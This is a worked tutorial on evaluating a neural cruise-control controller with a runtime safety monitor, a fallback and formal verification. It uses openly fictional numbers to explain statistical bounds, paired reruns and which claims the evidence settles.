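The numbers in this cruise-control example are fictional. The example uses a variant of the ACC benchmark in which each radar reading is wrong by up to 1 m. Episodes last 7.5 s instead of 5 s because almost nothing can go wrong in the first 5 s.

The evaluator writes down four claims before the first run:

1. The controller alone fails in fewer than 0.5% of episodes, with starting states and radar errors drawn uniformly.
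2. With the monitor and fallback, fewer than 0.5% of episodes fail, and the monitor raises an alarm in fewer than 4% of the episodes that would have been safe without it.
3. The monitor misses fewer than 20% of failures.
4. The controller alone never fails, whatever the permitted starting state and radar errors.

The monitor projects the gap two seconds ahead, and the fallback needs one second to act. The designer sets the alarm threshold on 5,000 separate episodes and then freezes it. The evaluator tests on 10,000 new episodes with fixed seeds, running each once with the monitor silent and once with the fallback active. At 10 ms per control step, all 25,000 runs take about 5 core-hours.

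The formal tool receives the same controller file, control period and limits on the radar error. It divides the lead car's position and both cars' speeds into ten equal ranges each, which gives 1,000 cells of initial states. At two minutes per cell, this takes about 33 core-hours.

### Four predicted failures and nine actual ones

In the silent run, 40 episodes fail. The monitor raises an alarm in 36 of them and in 300 of the 9,960 safe episodes, a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. Someone who had only this log might assume that every alarm prevents a failure and predict that four failures remain. The rerun with the fallback active has nine:

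- four without an alarm;
- three in which the alarm came too late;
- two in episodes that were safe until a false alarm triggered the fallback.

The alarm times in the log could have improved the prediction. Three alarms came less than a second before the violation, so an evaluator who knew how long the fallback takes would have predicted seven failures. The other two failures appear only in the rerun. The missed-failure rate is therefore 7/40, or 17.5%, although the monitor raised an alarm in 90% of failures.

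Late alarms are a serious problem in real systems too. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot at regular intervals and restarted it from each saved state, with and without a scripted recovery manoeuvre. On one set of tasks, 66 episodes failed. Only 34 of these had any saved state from which continuing or recovering was likely enough to succeed, and the last such state came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor for lack of progress detected 88% of the failures, but only at step 133 on average.

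The monitors did better on standard scores for detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when the researchers calculated the net effect of stopping and restarting after every alarm, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. All the failures were timeouts, so stopping early could save only time. A monitor that prevents collisions could be worth using even with many more false alarms.

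### Statistical verdicts

The first claim is inconclusive. With 40 failures in 10,000 episodes, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.52%, just above the limit. The claim would have passed with 38 failures. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.4% has only a 42% chance of passing this test, so the evaluator should have planned more episodes.

With the monitor and fallback, nine failures give an upper bound of 0.16% on the failure rate. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3.3%, so both parts of the second claim hold. Because the claim is accepted only if both parts pass, testing each at the 5% level keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it at 5% or less.

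The third claim is inconclusive, since seven missed failures out of 40 give an upper bound of about 30%.

Pairing each episode with its own rerun gives these counts:

| | Safe with fallback | Violation with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without fallback | 9,958 | 2 |
| Violation without fallback | 33 | 7 |

For a split of 33 to 2, McNemar's test gives a p-value of

2 × (1 + 35 + 595) / 2³⁵ = 0.00000004.

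*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of robot controllers, uses this exact test for fewer than 25 differing pairs and a chi-square approximation for larger numbers. Here the approximation would give a p-value about ten times higher, which makes no practical difference, but the exact test is just as easy to compute. The counts should appear next to the p-value, as they do in *NeutronGym* (2026), so that readers can see how few episodes decide the result.

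### When the fallback would do more harm than good

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, give a formula for the net effect of an intervention. Let b be the success rate without intervention, ρ the share of failures that the intervention rescues and β the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

ρ × (1 − b) − β × b.

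For the car, ρ is 33/40 and β is 2/9,960, so the success rate rises by 0.33 − 0.02 = 0.31 percentage points. The monitor raises about ten false alarms for each net failure prevented.

A better controller leaves fewer failures to prevent, but the false alarms and the harm they cause may stay the same. At a failure rate of 0.04%, the fallback would rescue about 3.3 episodes in 10,000 and still ruin two. Below about 0.024%, it would cause more failures than it prevents. This threshold is very uncertain because it is based on only two ruined episodes. The exact interval for that count gives a range of 0.003% to 0.09% for the threshold.

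### Checking the proof against the log

The formal tool verifies 700 of the 1,000 cells, refutes 20 and returns "unknown" for 280. One refuted cell is enough to refute the fourth claim. The evaluator then looks up the cell in which each logged episode started. The table uses a simplified case in which exactly ten episodes started in each cell.

| | Verified | Refuted | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
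| Cells | 700 | 20 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Episodes | 7,000 | 200 | 2,800 | 10,000 |
| Failures without the monitor | 0 | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| False alarms | 120 | 20 | 160 | 300 |
| Failures caused by the fallback | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Failures with the monitor | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

All 40 failures of the controller alone started outside the verified cells, as they should if the proofs are right. With the monitor added, one failure started inside a verified cell. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because they cover the learned controller and not the fallback.

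This check can still miss a wrong proof. Suppose the tool had wrongly verified a cell in which 13% of episodes fail, as in the refuted cells. Ten random episodes from that cell would have a 25% chance of all being safe.

What if three of the 40 failures had started in verified cells? A sound proof allows none, so the evaluator would have to find the cause before using any of the 700 proofs. The consequences depend on that cause:

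- **The simulator's time steps are too coarse.** Prebet and colleagues found crashes that disappeared with finer steps. Without the three failures, 37 would remain, and the upper bound for the controller alone would be 0.49%, enough to establish the first claim. But the evaluator can't simply delete them. All 10,000 episodes need a rerun with finer steps, which could also reveal new failures.
- **The radar errors exceeded 1 m.** The proofs may be right, but the simulator did not follow the agreed claim. The statistical results need a rerun too.
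- **The tool has a bug or uses the wrong equations.** All 700 proofs are then in doubt, because the same error could affect cells in which no failure happened to occur.

The refuted cells also need to be checked. If a random simulation violates a specification, the formal tool CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis because, as Sasaki and colleagues explain, simulations are not sound. The 14 failures in unknown cells should be checked the same way. If they started in 14 different cells and all are confirmed, the combined evidence refutes 34 cells and leaves 266 unknown. The formal tool's own results remain 20 refuted and 280 unknown.

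A region where safety is unknown can contain real failures even when a proof succeeds nearby. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports a failed attempt to prove an aircraft collision-avoidance system safe over its full operating range. The researchers proved safety for own-aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but a finer search then found a real counterexample at 964 feet per second.

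Low failure rates in random tests don't rule out refuted cells either. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested five navigation controllers that had no collisions in 100 random trials. A formal tool found unsafe inputs for all five. These results are compatible, since 100 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 3%.

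### Running the monitor only where the proof fails

In the verified cells, the monitor can only raise false alarms, so the evaluator considers switching it off there. According to the log, 120 of the 300 false alarms started in these cells, so switching it off would leave 180, a 40% reduction. The cells hold 70% of the episodes, and if false alarms were spread evenly over the safe episodes, only about 89 would remain. More remain because this monitor tends to raise false alarms in close calls, which are also hard to prove safe.

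The combined design has eight failures, one fewer than before, because the fallback no longer turns a safe episode in a verified cell into a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.14%. Calculating this requires no new simulations, because the evaluator takes the outcomes in verified cells from the silent run and the other outcomes from the run with the fallback. The upper bound remains valid because the proofs, not the test results, determined where to switch off the monitor.

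So the proofs take about 33 core-hours and prevent 120 false alarms and one failure per 10,000 episodes. Some of the unknown cells may be provable with more computation. If the tool split each of them into eight pieces and verified half the pieces, the verified share would rise from 70% to 84%. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) used this method on the same kind of collision-avoidance system. It started with 198,764 cells, split the unproved ones up to twice and proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states in about 12 days. It also suggested switching to a more robust controller wherever the proof had failed.

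Later designs check at every step whether the robot is in a verified region. In 2024 experiments with navigation controllers, a "shield" that replaces unsafe actions had to be active between 1% and 62% of the time, depending on the controller. For the robot navigation task, however, the researchers used a probabilistic method to find the safe regions instead of a full proof.

The share of inputs verified as safe is a poor guide to how often a shield will intervene. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's controller into a large network that interprets images and instructions and a small one that chooses the action. Their tool only had to check the small network, and it gives a high-confidence guarantee rather than a strict proof. For indoor navigation, it certified 79% of the possible inputs, and the shield replaced 0.12% of actions. For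 outdoor navigation, it certified 83%, yet the shield replaced 0.74%. The intervention rate depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region and chooses an unsafe action there.

The shield eliminated violations in all the simulated tests, but one indoor controller's success rate fell from 80% to 68%. On a real robot, 18 runs with the shield had no collisions, compared with a 28% collision rate without it. With so few runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%.

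The car's combined design has two further limits. Each proof covers only the first 7.5 s after a start in a verified cell, with the lead car braking exactly as specified. On a longer drive, the car enters states outside the initial set, so the monitor would have to come back on unless a new proof covers them. The car also determines its starting cell from a radar reading that may be wrong by 1 m. The monitor should therefore stay on near the edge of a verified cell, so the design would avoid somewhat fewer than 120 false alarms.

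### What changes without each control

Suppose the designer tunes the monitor on the test episodes by trying 20 versions and reporting the best. If every version has a true missed-failure rate of 17.5% and their misses are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one version misses three or fewer of the 40 failures. With three misses, the upper bound on the missed-failure rate falls from 30% to 18%, and the third claim changes from inconclusive to established, although no version is better than the original.

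Even a threshold set on separate data can transfer badly to new tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but measured a rate of 26.5% on held-out tasks.

Suppose the run with the fallback uses new seeds, so its episodes are no longer paired with those of the run without it, and it again has nine failures. The drop from 40 failures to nine is still clear, with a p-value of about 0.00001. But if the evaluator still matches the episodes by number, the 40 old failures and nine new ones will almost certainly fall in different episodes. The fallback then appears to rescue all 40 failures and cause nine, instead of the 33 and two found with paired seeds. The failure rate below which the fallback seems to do more harm than good rises from 0.024% to 0.09%.

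A placebo run, which repeats the episodes without intervention, would reveal the mistake. Sheng and colleagues included such a run for a robot controller that chooses its actions partly at random. On one task, 63.5% of failed episodes succeeded after a correction, but 43.2% succeeded when rerun without one. When the researchers also fixed the seed for the controller's own randomness, three repeats of 100 episodes agreed every time.

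Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 14,000 episodes per run for the same precision. The gain from pairing is moderate because the correlation between paired outcomes is only 0.37. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports correlations that typically exceeded 0.9 in an economic simulation. A good fallback lowers the correlation because it changes the outcome of most episodes that would have failed.

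Leaving out the 280 unknown cells raises the verified share from 70% to 97% (700 of 720). An engineer who trusted that figure might run the monitor only in the 20 refuted cells. This would cut false alarms to 20, but the 14 failures in unknown cells would happen without protection, bringing the total to 18 failures instead of eight. The upper bound on the failure rate, 0.27%, would still be below the limit, so that check alone would not reveal the mistake.

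### The report table

| Claim | Result | 95% upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone: failures below 0.5% | 40 of 10,000 | 0.52% | Inconclusive: precision |
| With monitor: failures below 0.5% | 9 of 10,000 | 0.16% | Established |
| With monitor: false alarms below 4% | 300 of 9,960 | 3.3% | Established |
| Monitor: missed failures below 20% | 7 of 40 | 30% | Inconclusive: precision |
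| Controller alone: no failure from any start | 700 cells verified, 20 refuted, 280 unknown | None | Refuted |
| Controller alone: no failure from the 700 verified cells | No failure in 7,000 episodes | None needed | Settled for an altered claim |
| Combined design: failures below 0.5% | 8 of 10,000 | 0.14% | Established |
| Combined design: false alarms below 4% | 180 of 9,960 | 2.0% | Established |

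The evaluator adds the paired result (33 rescued, two newly failed) below the table, along with the computing time, which was 5 core-hours for the simulations and 33 for the proofs.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Do the counts add up? Here, seven failures that the fallback did not prevent and two that it caused make nine.
2. Does the claimed benefit come from a rerun with the fallback active, or only from recorded alarms?
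3. Did a placebo run with the same seeds reproduce every outcome? If not, how many changed?
4. Which episodes determined the monitor's threshold, and how many versions did the designer try?
5. Did the evaluator set the limits and the number of episodes before seeing any results?
6. Does the verified share include the unknown cells in its denominator?
7. Did any logged failure of the controller alone start in a verified cell, and how many episodes tested those cells?
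8. Wherever the monitor is off, does a proof cover the starting state, the duration and the other cars' behaviour?
9. At what failure rate would the fallback start to cause more failures than it prevents?
10. What did the proof add to the monitor's result, and how much computing did it take?
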